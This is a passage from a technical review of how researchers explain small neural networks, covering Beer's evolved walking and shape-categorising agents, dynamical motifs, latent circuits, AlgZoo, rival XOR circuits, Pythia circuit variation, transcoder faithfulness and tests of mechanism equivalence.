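Their unit of description was the *dynamical module*, a set of neurons that switch together from one nearly stable state to another while their inputs from the rest of the network stay almost constant. During the switch, an analyst has to follow only the neurons in the module. For a one-neuron module, the problem reduces to the equation above, with S as a constant.

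The equation also shows how one module can trigger the next. Suppose the neuron with w = 6 is in its low state. As S rises, the low state and the unstable state move towards each other, then meet and disappear at about S = 0.42. Only the high state is left, so the neuron switches on. Its new output changes the input to other neurons, which may then lose their own stable state. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher found that the walking rhythm could be understood as a closed chain of such events, in which each module destabilises the next.

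All 30 circuits could be decomposed in this way, and some of the one-neuron modules had a specific function. However, the division into modules often changed within a single walking cycle. A fixed division of such a circuit would be wrong for part of every cycle.

The group also tested the idea quantitatively on an evolved walking circuit. Dynamical modules accounted for how long each phase of the rhythm lasted and predicted the effects of parameter changes. They also revealed ways to change several parameters together that left the overall dynamics almost the same. Predicting these effects is harder than matching a performance score, because a model can match the original circuit's score and still respond differently to a new parameter value.

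It is less clear how far the method extends. The 30 circuits were small and were the best of their populations. Walking performance improved with the number of interneurons, but Beer, Chiel and Gallagher saw no compelling reason to expect larger circuits to be functionally decomposable unless some other constraint makes them so. Larger circuits, which most need simplifying, may therefore be harder to simplify.

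### An agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, studied a harder case, in which the agent's movement constantly changes the network's input. The agent moved left and right along the ground and had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Seven rays spread over 30 degrees measured the distance to the object, and each fed one sensory neuron. The sensory neurons fed five fully interconnected interneurons, which drove two motor neurons. The left and right halves of the network mirrored each other.

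Fitness depended only on the horizontal distance between agent and object at the end of the fall. The best agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 starting positions used during evolution and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random ones. It centred itself under any object and then scanned back and forth. Under a circle, the scans narrowed until the agent stopped, but under a diamond it eventually made a large movement away.

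Beer showed by experiment that the agent responded mainly to an object's width. Circles were 30 units wide and diamonds about 42, and the agent switched from catching to avoiding at about 33. Adding a single corner to the left or right side of a circle made the agent avoid it, while a corner pointing down at the agent made little difference.

He also tried to find when the agent decided by changing the falling object from a circle to a diamond, or the reverse, partway down. As he made the change later and later, the outcome flipped several times between catching and avoiding. The agent seemed to commit and then become uncommitted again, and its choice became stable only when its movement was nearly complete. An explanation that assigned the decision to one unit at one time would be wrong for this agent.

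#### Trajectories and a prediction

The network, the agent and the falling object together have 16 state variables, one for each of the 14 neurons and two for the object's position relative to the agent. The combined system has no fixed points because the object never stops falling. Beer plotted its trajectories using the object's two coordinates and the output of one interneuron, a combination he chose after examining many others.

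The trajectories formed two bundles, mostly according to which side the object started on. As the agent scanned a circle, the bundles crossed three times, then met a fourth time and merged directly above the agent, resulting in a catch. With wider objects, the bundles crossed fewer times before separating.

This explained why, when Beer tested shapes between a circle and a diamond, the agent mistakenly caught some that were almost diamonds, about 40 units wide. For these shapes, the bundles happened to merge at their third meeting. Beer reasoned that even wider objects should make them merge at the second meeting and then at the first, so the agent should also catch some diamonds much wider than any it had evolved with. It did, at widths from about 47.7 to 54.5 and increasingly often from about 59 upwards. It is hard to see how a list of important neurons would have led to this prediction.

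#### What belongs to the network, the body and the environment

Describing the trajectories does not explain what produces them, so Beer separated the agent from its environment. He held an object still at each position in the agent's field of view and calculated how fast the agent would eventually move. With the object fixed, the network receives constant input and settles at a fixed point.

The resulting map divides the field of view into regions where the agent moves towards the object, regions where it moves away, and a central region where it stops. The agent scans because it moves towards the object but its neurons take time to respond, so it overshoots and turns back. Beer calls this lag "neuronal inertia". After several scans, a circle enters the central region when the network has too little inertia left to carry the agent past it, so the agent stops. For a diamond, the regions where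 the agent moves away are larger, so it turns aside before it can stop.

The network therefore supplies a preferred speed for each object position and a lag in reaching that speed. When Beer shortened the interneurons' time constants, which reduces the lag, performance fell sharply. The body supplies the rays, whose angles determine where the regions begin, and the movement that sweeps the object across them. The environment supplies the object's width and its steady fall. For a diamond, the height of the top of the central region is

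y = m₆w/2

where m₆ is the slope of the sixth ray and w is now the width of the object. Widening a diamond by 10 per cent therefore raises the top of this region by 10 per cent. Beer used this relationship to calculate the widths at which the extra catches should begin, and the results were fairly accurate.

The agent needs both its network and the objects' fall to tell circles from diamonds. When Beer held objects still at a height of 75 units, the agent centred itself under circles and avoided diamonds. At a height of 50, it did the opposite. He concluded that the distinction between circles and diamonds arises only when the network controls this body in this environment. He also found no neuron that detected circles or corners, since the interneurons were active at several points in both kinds of trial.

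#### Back to the neurons

Beer saw dynamics as compatible with studying parts. He argued that explaining the behaviour, and not just characterising it, requires decomposing the system and studying how its components interact. For example, the central region exists because sensory inhibition of the interneurons outweighs excitation when the object covers the middle five rays or all seven. In the final scan before a catch, interneuron 12 becomes active and inhibits interneuron 9, which had been driving the movement.

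If this is correct, cutting the connection from 12 to 9 just as a circle enters the central region should make the agent overshoot. Beer cut it at that moment, and the agent avoided circles it would otherwise have caught. He could make such a precise prediction, about one connection at one point in the behaviour, only because he already understood the trajectories.

However, Beer also simplified the network. Interneuron 10 seemed likely to be off most of the time, and removing it hardly affected performance on diamonds (99.38 to 99.18 per cent). Performance on circles fell from 95.08 to 88.77 per cent, which more than doubles the shortfall from 100 per cent. Beer attributed this drop to a small but crucial effect at one point in the behaviour, and judged it small enough to leave the neuron out of the rest of his analysis. His account of the neurons therefore also describes a reduced network,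 and it is noticeably incomplete for circles.

Beer also studied only one agent in this detail, and others can behave differently. Fitzpatrick, in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, evolved another agent for the same task. It too relied on width, but changing the object's shape could influence it only during a limited period. The activity of every interneuron correlated with the object's width, so Fitzpatrick could not tell from recordings which ones mattered, and instead briefly perturbed each one at different times. When the object was a diamond, perturbing either of two interneurons during the sensitive period made the agent treat it as a circle, while perturbing the other three had little effect at any time.

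That result shows that sensitivity can be concentrated in a few neurons for a short time, even when information about the object is spread across all of them. It doesn't show that a circuit of two neurons would be enough, because a kick tests how well the network recovers from a disturbance to one neuron, and a neuron can be essential even if its state quickly returns to normal. Removing the other three would be a separate test.

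### Choosing which dynamics to include

Nobody can draw all the trajectories of a large network, so dynamical explanations also have to select which ones to show. Much of the recent work uses networks that have no body and are trained by gradient descent on tasks from neuroscience. The experimenter controls the inputs and can keep them constant long enough to find fixed points.

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on up to 15 related tasks, such as remembering a direction and later responding in the same or the opposite direction. They describe the networks' fixed points as a "skeleton" of the dynamics. A *dynamical motif* is the pattern of activity around a set of fixed points that carries out a particular computation for a given input. Examples are a ring of fixed points that stores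 a direction, and an unstable point that pushes activity to one side or the other of a category boundary.

Two tasks can have similar fixed points without the network reusing them, so Driscoll and colleagues changed the input from one condition to the other in small steps and tracked the fixed points. In one network, the ring that stored a direction during the delay persisted as the input changed to the response signal. It only rotated, from an orientation that did not affect the output to one that did. The network therefore used the same ring for memory and response, rather than copying the memory to a separate response circuit.

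The same method distinguished two tasks that did not share a motif, one requiring a delayed response in the opposite direction and the other an immediate response in the same direction. Partway through changing the input from one task's to the other's, the relevant fixed point jumped to a distant location. A jump is weaker evidence than a smooth path because, as Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge, another way of changing the inputs might have connected the two points.

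When Driscoll and colleagues compared how tasks process a stimulus, they kept only the fixed point closest to the network's state at the end of the stimulus period (in the category tasks, the closest unstable one). A network could have several to hundreds of other fixed points, relevant to other periods of the tasks. Keeping only the closest one is reasonable if nearby fixed points control how the network's state moves. In Beer's agent, though, the input changes before the network can settle. The nearest fixed point at any moment therefore doesn't determine where the activity goes next, and Beer had to include the lag as well.

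Sometimes a motif corresponds to a set of units. In networks whose units could have only positive activity, Driscoll and colleagues found clusters of units that were active in tasks with similar requirements. Silencing one cluster impaired only the tasks with a delayed response and disrupted the fixed points for the response but not those for the stimulus. In networks whose units could also have negative activity, similar clusters were patterns spread across many units.

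Driscoll and colleagues attribute the motifs' alignment with single units to positive activity combined with a training penalty on high activity. A CTRNN neuron's output is also always positive, but evolution usually includes no such penalty, so the motifs of an evolved network, if it has any, may not line up with its neurons.

### Low-rank connectivity

It is also possible to simplify the connections mathematically without deleting any neurons. The connections of a recurrent network with N neurons form an N × N matrix J. In a *low-rank* network, this matrix is a sum of a few simple ones:

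J = (1/N) Σᵣ mᵣnᵣᵀ

Each nᵣ is a list of N numbers that combines the activity of all the neurons into a single value, and mᵣ sends that value back to them in fixed proportions. With rank one, the neurons influence each other only through one shared value, however many there are. Every neuron may still connect to every other, so a wiring diagram would look as complicated as before.

Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, used low-rank networks to study how a network ignores irrelevant information. Their task provides two streams of evidence, and a context signal indicates which one should determine the choice. The network stores the accumulated evidence along a line of fixed points. Linearising the dynamics near that line gives a *selection vector* s. An input I moves the activity along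 the line by an amount proportional to I · s, and any other effect of the input fades.

A context signal can therefore make the network ignore an input in two ways, by changing how the neurons represent the input or by changing the selection vector. The difference between the relevant and irrelevant contexts is

Δ(I · s) = ΔI · s̄ + Ī · Δs

where Δ is the change between contexts and a bar indicates the average over them. Suppose I and s are both (1, 0) in the relevant context, so that I · s = 1. If the input changes to (0, 1) in the irrelevant context, I · s becomes 0. It also becomes 0 if the input stays the same and the selection vector changes to (0, 1).

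Zhang and colleagues found that rank-one networks can do the task, but only by changing the representation of the input. They then built a rank-three network by hand that used only the selection vector. So the rank of the connections limits which mechanisms are possible, and rank is a property of the wiring as a whole rather than of any particular connection.

### Latent circuits and the perturbations that test them

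Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, try to combine the clarity of a small wiring diagram with a description of activity across the whole network. Their *latent circuit* has a few nodes, each of which corresponds to a pattern of activity over all the neurons:

y = Qx
dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)
z = w_out x

Here y is the activity of the full network's neurons, x is the activity of the nodes, u is the input and z is the output. The function f sets negative values to zero. Each column of Q is the activity pattern for one node. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The fitting procedure adjusts Q and the three weight matrices to reproduce the full network's activity and outputs.

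Langdon and Engel applied the method to a network of 50 neurons trained to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. They used a latent circuit with eight nodes: two each for context, colour, motion and choice. It explained 96 per cent of the variance in the network's activity on new data. The node for the colour context inhibited the motion nodes, and the node for the motion context inhibited the colour nodes. This inhibition suppressed the irrelevant information before it could influence the choice.

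If the latent circuit describes the full network correctly, the connection matrix W_rec of the full network should satisfy

QᵀW_recQ = w_rec

The left side measures how strongly the activity patterns influence each other through the real connections. Langdon and Engel found that it closely matched the latent circuit, with a correlation of 0.89. They had fitted the latent circuit using only activity, so the connections provided an independent check.

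They then tested the mechanism by intervention. Changing the latent connection from node j to node i by an amount δ corresponds to changing the full network's connection matrix by δqᵢqⱼᵀ, where qᵢ and qⱼ are the activity patterns of the two nodes. If each pattern were spread evenly over the 50 neurons, this would change all 2,500 connections by only about 0.02δ each, so pruning connections one at a time could easily miss the structure.

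When Langdon and Engel weakened the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes, colour began to influence choices on motion trials in both the latent circuit and the full network. When they weakened the connection from the red node to the node for choosing right, both networks chose right less often on colour trials. This is good evidence of mechanistic faithfulness, because the small model predicted the effects of changes inside the large one. But the evidence comes from two kinds of change, and the comparison mainly tested whether behaviour shifted in the same way.

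The result also makes the disagreement between circuit and dynamical explanations look less absolute. Langdon and Engel found a selection vector in their networks too, and concluded that it was a local linear description of the same inhibitory mechanism. But their eight nodes are not eight neurons, so someone who kept the eight most important neurons and deleted the other 42 would be making a different claim.

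### When a model fits for the wrong reason

A small model can reproduce activity by a mechanism that the full network doesn't use. Langdon and Engel give this as their reason for testing their latent circuit by perturbation. The risk is greatest when the model includes only some of the network's neurons.

Suppose that neuron A's activity decays with a time constant of 1 second and drives neuron B, which has a time constant of 10 milliseconds, in a network with no loops. B's activity follows A's, so it also takes about a second to fade. An analyst who records only B, and knows its time constant, can fit this activity almost perfectly with a linear model in which B has a self-connection of weight 0.99, because the self-connection lengthens the time constant to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 second. The model wrongly represents B as maintaining a memory through feedback, when B only follows its input.

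Silencing B for a moment would reveal the mistake, but more recordings of B under the same conditions would not. The memory would be lost in the model, whereas in the real network B would recover within a few hundredths of a second because A is still active. An analyst can record every neuron in an evolved network, but could still make the same mistake by fitting a model only to the neurons they have decided to keep.

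Recording every neuron may not solve the problem either, because the analysis may discard the relevant difference. Zhang and colleagues discuss two models of the context task, one that changes the representation of the input and one that changes the selection vector. The two look similar when researchers average the activity over trials and plot it in the usual way. The irrelevant input remains visible in both, because a network that stops an input from affecting its choice may still represent it in a direction orthogonal to the selection vector.

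The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of data. Langdon and Engel fitted their latent circuit to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys and again found that irrelevant information was suppressed. When they fitted the same recordings with a model whose nodes could not influence each other, they found weaker suppression, as earlier studies had, and both patterns were present in the data.

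They could not perturb the monkeys' neurons to decide between them, so they examined trials on which the monkeys made mistakes and the relevant and irrelevant information favoured opposite choices. On these trials, the irrelevant information was less suppressed, as their mechanism predicts. This supports the latent circuit, but the evidence is correlational. The activity patterns in the model also accounted for only 11 and 7 per cent of the total variance in the two animals' recordings. Evolved networks allow the stronger test, perturbation, because every connection can be changed.

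### A small network that nobody fully understands

Complete access does not guarantee an explanation. AlgZoo, a collection of small networks released in January 2026, contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. They are trained, not evolved, and their tasks are simple. The developers have worked longest on recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest. The network's state changes according to

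hₜ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ₋₁ + W_hi xₜ)

where xₜ is the next number and ReLU sets negative values to zero. One version has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers. It has 256 recurrent weights, 16 input weights and 160 output weights, for a total of 432 parameters, and it answers correctly 95.3 per cent of the time. When they released it, the developers had put substantial effort into this network and did not fully understand it.

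Their standard for an explanation is unusually strict. It has to produce an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on examples and counting the correct answers. Isolating a circuit and measuring its score would not qualify, since that is also counting. The developers judge such estimates in two ways:

- They compare the error of the estimate with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation.
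- They count how many bits of surprise remain, both in the explanation itself and in the network's behaviour once the explanation is known. Full understanding requires a total no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

A version with two neurons and 10 parameters meets this standard. The developers calculated from its weights that it should fail about once in 13,000 trials, which is very close to the measured rate. They consider a version with 32 parameters more or less understood. Checking every case is impossible for the network with 432 parameters, because the number of cases grows exponentially with sequence length.

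Parts of the larger network are clear. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost no input from the others, and their weights are close to +1, −1 or 0. To a good approximation, they follow

h₂(t) = h₂(t−1) + h₄(t−1)
h₄(t) = ReLU(xₜ − h₂(t−1) − h₄(t−1))

Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 adds the amount by which a new number exceeds it. If the inputs are 0.3, 1.2 and 0.7, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 0.3 and 1.2, and neuron 4 takes the values 0.3, 0.9 and 0. Their sums are 0.3, 1.2 and 1.2.

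Neurons 6, 7 and 1 build on this pair. Neuron 1, for example, approximately calculates the maximum of all the numbers except one recent one, minus the latest number. A network that the developers designed by hand using the same idea reaches 99 per cent accuracy but needs 22 neurons. The trained network has only 16, so it must also do something else. The small circuit is nearly isolated, has a precise function and follows from the weights, but it still doesn't explain how often the network succeeds.

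One reader has since found that the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 is close to a linear function of the largest number so far, the second largest and the time since the largest appeared. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy. The network can also be described by its dynamics. After the largest number arrives, the network's state follows a spiral, and the output weights convert its position on the spiral into a position in the sequence. A smaller shift in the state, about a quarter of the size, indicates which of the two largest numbers came first.

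Some of this work simplified the task by setting all inputs except the two largest to zero. The network then answers correctly every time. This simplification makes the main mechanism easier to see, but it removes the errors that an estimate of accuracy has to account for.

One of the developers asked whether the description could be turned into such an estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reply, a partial answer, was that each ReLU either passes its input unchanged or outputs zero, so once we know which neurons are active at each moment, the remaining steps combine into a single linear operation. When the largest number comes first, three directions in the network's state account for 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in the output. When it comes second, one direction accounts for 87 to 93 per cent. This compactly describes how the network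 turns its state into an answer, but it does not yet predict how often the answer is right.

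## Different circuits that reproduce the same behaviour

The 16-neuron AlgZoo network can be described by its neurons or by its dynamics, and both descriptions can be true at once. The problem is harder when two explanations contradict each other and both pass every test. The mechanism is then *non-identifiable*. The term comes from statistics, where parameters are identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one set of values.

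C1 and C2 were separate networks that reached the centre of the same arena by different mechanisms. A single network with fixed weights can also have several rival explanations.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a feedforward network to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which to keep and which to delete.

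XOR can come from several combinations of simpler logic gates. One is "at least one input is on, but not both", and another is "only the first is on, or only the second is". A full explanation has to say which gates the network uses and which neurons compute them. Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions:

- **Circuit first:** They ran every circuit with everything else deleted, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they then listed the ways to read every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activity. The circuits had 536 such readings on average, or 45,543 in total.
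- **Algorithm first:** They took two logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the gates inside each formula. To test a candidate, they copied the neurons' activity from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect placements, including some for each formula.

So even if an explanation passes every copying test like the one suggested earlier for neuron 2 in the comparison task, competing explanations may pass them too.

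These totals probably overstate the disagreement. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.6 when neither input is on, 0.2 when one is on and −0.2 when both are. If we count activity above 0 as "on", the neuron is a NAND gate, which is off only when both inputs are on. If we set the threshold at 0.4, it is a NOR gate, which is on only when both inputs are off. One of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues examined had 24 valid readings. In half of them, one neuron was a NAND gate, and in the other half it was a NOR gate. The two interpretations describe the same activity and differ only in the threshold. Describing the neuron's activity as a count of its active inputs would remove the ambiguity.

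Some of the competing algorithms are also very similar. In another XOR network, 4 of 56 formulas had perfect placements. Two of these, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", used the same neurons and differed only in which level of activity meant "on". However, each formula allowed a choice of two neurons for one of its gates, which is a real difference in where the network computes that gate.

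Unused connections also inflate the count of circuits. If ten connections never affect the output, an analyst can keep or delete each one, so one mechanism yields 1,024 circuits that reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Evolved networks have vestigial parts, so they could easily produce large counts this way.

Even so, unique explanations were rare. Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with several logic gates and with hidden layers of two to five neurons. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of explanations rose with hidden-layer size, from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit-first numbers are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that omitted more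 than 30 per cent of the network.

The number of explanations fell as a network of fixed size had to compute more gates in parallel, up to four, and did not change significantly beyond that. Extra tasks presumably leave less spare capacity, so a controller that evolved to do several things may have fewer rival explanations than one with a single task.

The problem also appeared with more realistic data. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then searched its last few layers, which had only three neurons each. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output of these layers. Each could be combined with any working circuit for the earlier layers, which were too large to search.

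Méloux and colleagues doubt that an analyst can choose between circuits by size alone, because the smallest circuit may not be unique, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit is even harder to justify for evolved networks, since selection usually doesn't favour small mechanisms.

A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation only needs to be useful, for example by predicting behaviour or showing how to change it. Two explanations can both meet this standard, as do the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms. But two circuits may lead researchers to silence different neurons to stop a behaviour, and the full network may respond to only one of these interventions. Testing both interventions can then show which circuit is more useful.

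### Trying to break the tie

Experiments in 2026 tested whether additional evidence could distinguish between the perfect circuits. The networks again learned XOR, this time with two hidden layers of two neurons each. An exhaustive search found several perfect circuits, many of which did not contain one another. Some had the same neurons and the same number of connections, but the connections were arranged differently.

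The experimenters grouped the circuits by which neurons they kept, and represented each group by the version with the most connections. Two circuits stood out, which we can call P and Q:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Add noise to the inputs | No clear winner |
| Multiply the inputs, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10) | No clear winner |
| Change a neuron inside the circuit, within its normal range | P predicts the full network slightly better |
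| Change a neuron inside the circuit to an extreme value | Most circuits pass |
| Change a neuron outside the circuit, within its normal range | Both pass |
| Change a neuron outside the circuit to an extreme value | Both fail |

Setting neurons inside the circuit to extreme values was probably uninformative because it pushed them to the flat ends of their response curves, where every circuit behaves alike. The last test is more worrying, because even extreme changes to the omitted neurons would have no effect if those neurons were irrelevant. One could reasonably reply that the omitted neurons never reach such values in normal use, but then the circuit explains the network's behaviour only in normal use.

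The experimenters then treated each circuit as a single part and swapped either its activity or the rest of the network's activity between runs on different inputs. Several circuits were perfectly sufficient and perfectly necessary by this measure. P scored highest on two other measures, one of whether the rest of the network could produce the answer without the circuit and one of whether changing the rest disturbed the answer.

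However, every version of P with fewer connections scored the same. This must happen if the test replaces the activity of whole neurons, because the score then does not depend on which connections a circuit keeps. The experiments therefore identified a set of neurons but not the connections between them.

The rankings also depended on how the full network was trained. P and Q came from a network trained on noisy inputs. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, one leading circuit was more robust to noise, while another did better on inputs far from the training data. Some circuits outperformed the full network under noise. Training with almost no noise constrains the network only near the four standard inputs, so its behaviour elsewhere is partly accidental. A complete explanation would have to reproduce this accidental behaviour, but a circuit can lack the parts that cause it.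 These are informal results from very small networks, and the margin between P and Q was often small.

The networks in these experiments were all feedforward, but a feedforward network is a recurrent network whose feedback weights are all zero. Matching behaviour therefore cannot guarantee a unique circuit for recurrent networks in general. The experiments do not establish how often an evolved recurrent network has more than one plausible circuit. A circuit for a recurrent network has to match a whole series of outputs with the same connections at every time step, which could rule out many circuits that would match the four rows of an XOR table.

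For the smallest evolved networks, an analyst could test every circuit and count those that reproduce the behaviour. Each of Candadai and Izquierdo's three-neuron networks has 512 fixed circuits, so all 100 networks would require testing 51,200. It would be best to count only circuits that lose the behaviour if anything more is removed, so that unused connections do not inflate the total.

### Different circuits from different inputs

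An analyst may also find different circuits by running the same search on different inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits extracted from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model read five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and then had to copy the target.

The researchers used five versions of the same task, with different sets of words. Four versions used words from different frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and the fifth mixed them in proportion to their natural frequency. For each version and model, the researchers drew new words three times and ran the ACDC search each time.

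The circuits for rarer words were consistently larger in all but the smallest model. In the largest model, they kept 3.2 per cent of all connections, compared with 2.5 per cent for the most common words. The rare-word circuits also worked better on common words than the common-word circuits did on rare ones. One possible explanation is that the model uses additional, specialised components to process rare words.

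But repeated searches on words of the same frequency also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three circuits. Across the five models, the difference between frequency bands was only about 0.5 to 1.6 times the standard deviation between repeated searches.

The researchers then tested whether the band-specific connections were specialised for their band. They started with the connections common to all five versions, added those found in only one version, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, the gain was 0.756 on the band where the search had found the added connections and 0.733 on the others. The second gain divided by the first is the *transfer efficiency*, here 97 per cent. It ranged from 81 to 97 per cent across the models, and should have been much lower if the connections were specialised. Adding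 the same number of random connections raised accuracy by at most 0.03.

In the four larger models, the common core could also be completed without any band-specific connections. Connections shared by at least three of the five versions recovered at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy. Band-specific connections therefore helped when added to the core but were unnecessary once enough shared connections were present, which suggests that the two kinds can substitute for each other.

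The counts from XOR networks raised the concern that a single circuit might hide rival mechanisms. In Pythia, however, apparently different circuits seem to be different samples of one mechanism. As with Wang and colleagues' parallel circuits, ACDC keeps only as many interchangeable connections as needed, and small differences in the inputs can change which ones it keeps.

One way to reduce this problem is to test both removing connections and restoring them. If either of two connections is enough for the behaviour, removing just one doesn't reveal its importance, but restoring either one to a network that lacks both brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs both connections, removing either one stops it, but restoring only one has no effect. Using both tests can therefore detect both kinds of dependence, at least for pairs of connections.

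The Pythia researchers also found that a less strict evaluation raised the core's accuracy. When they kept every outgoing connection of each component in the core, instead of only the selected connections, accuracy in the largest model rose by 0.85. An analyst who selects neurons for a reduced network and keeps all their connections may get a similarly inflated result.

Two gaps remain in the case for a single mechanism. The researchers copied internal activity at the final word from one band to another, and in the four larger models the output followed the copied activity at least 94 per cent of the time. But the layers with the best results were close to the output, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model. The model may already have computed its answer by then, so the result is weak evidence of how it did so. The researchers also lacked a case with two mechanisms known to be different. They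 tried to create one by changing the order of the target and the preceding words, but the model could not do that version of the task at all. We therefore do not know how reliably their tests would detect specialisation.

The same caution applies to an evolved robot controller. Suppose one search uses runs that start near the wall and another uses runs that start near the centre. If the searches return different circuits, the analyst should repeat each search and test each circuit on the other search's runs before concluding that the controller has two mechanisms.

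### The right output from a different computation

Sometimes the output is correct but the mechanism is different. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how this can happen with a *transcoder*, which replaces one layer of a network. A transcoder learns to predict the layer's output from its input while keeping as few units active as possible, so that people can follow the computation more easily.

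The original layer computes the absolute value of each input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each output depends only on its own input. Trained on random inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly this solution. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder developed a unit that responded specifically to p, with an output of the form

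p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

where λ and b are constants. If λ = 1 and b = 2, the sum p·x is 3 when the input is p, so the unit outputs exactly p. That is the right answer, because the absolute values of p are the same as p. The original layer, however, has no special treatment for p.

This shortcut helps because the transcoder can represent p with one active unit instead of three. The strength of the effect depended on how often p appeared multiplied by how strongly training rewarded sparse activity.

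The original layer and the special unit respond differently to a small change in the input. If the third input falls from 1 to 0.9, the original layer outputs 1, 1 and 0.9. The special unit on its own outputs 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, because it computes all three outputs from the same sum. The original layer's Jacobian at p has nonzero entries only on the diagonal, while the special unit's has them everywhere in the first three rows and columns.

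Olah therefore tried *Jacobian matching*, which penalises the transcoder for having different sensitivities from the original. Comparing the complete matrices would be expensive, so the method compares their effects on a random vector v:

penalty = ‖J_original v − J_transcoder v‖²

The penalty, averaged over random vectors, is proportional to the squared difference between the Jacobian matrices. It removed the memorising unit, but some remaining units were still slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and warns that a transcoder could learn to match the Jacobian without adopting the right mechanism.

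The same check would help with reduced models of recurrent networks. In the earlier example, a slow neuron A drives a fast neuron B, and a model fitted to B alone includes a self-connection that the real B doesn't have. With a time step of 1 millisecond, each unit of change in B's current state changes its next state by 0.9 in the real network and by 0.999 in the fitted model. The two can therefore produce the same activity but have measurably different Jacobians.

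Small errors accumulate more easily in a reduced recurrent network that runs on its own, because each state is an input to the next step. Comparing only the final outputs leaves every intermediate step unchecked. A transcoder, by contrast, replaces one step at a time and is trained to match the original network's activity at each step, which limits how far the two mechanisms can diverge.

### When two explanations count as the same

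We need to define when two explanations are equivalent to decide whether rival explanations conflict. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this definition, different weights and circuits can count as the same mechanism.

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by sampling. For each of two networks, they create a variant by changing parts outside its circuit. They then check whether the variant's internal activity is closer to that of its own parent or to that of the other network, where closeness means how well a linear transformation converts one into the other. After n rounds, each with one comparison per network, the score is

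congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where s is the number of comparisons in which the variant was closer to its own parent. If the networks share a mechanism, this should happen about half the time, so s is about n and the score is close to 1. If variants are always closer to their own parents, s = 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. All of the networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so accuracy could not distinguish the algorithms, but comparing the networks' internal activity did. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

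Sun and Toneva also compared language models on the task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. Congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. However, Sun and Toneva used those earlier circuits to decide which components they could change while preserving the mechanism. If the circuits are incomplete, some variants may not preserve it, so the method still partly depends on choosing the right circuit.

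Their theorems set limits on how different two explanations can be. The upper limit is

distance between explanations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

Here d measures how badly a linear transformation converts one network's activity into the other's, and Δ is an upper bound on the difference between their outputs. Each κ measures how much the implementations of one explanation can differ. The δ terms measure how badly linear functions translate between a layer's activity and the final output, and ω measures how much relevant detail the recorded activity omits.

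The limit is useful only if all these terms are small. An explanation as vague as "the network compares two numbers" fits many different implementations, so its κ is large and the theorem provides very little information. There is also a lower limit. If d is much larger than δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, the two explanations cannot be equivalent. Neither theorem shows whether an explanation shared by two networks is the right one.

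The definitions assume a computation without loops. Unrolling a recurrent network over a fixed number of steps satisfies this assumption, but memory causes another difficulty. Suppose the network in the comparison task has seen a cue of 4 and is waiting for the probe. The correct answer will be +1 if the probe is 5 and −1 if it is 3, but the network's state is the same in both cases. Any prediction of the answer from that state must therefore be wrong by at least 1 in at least one case.

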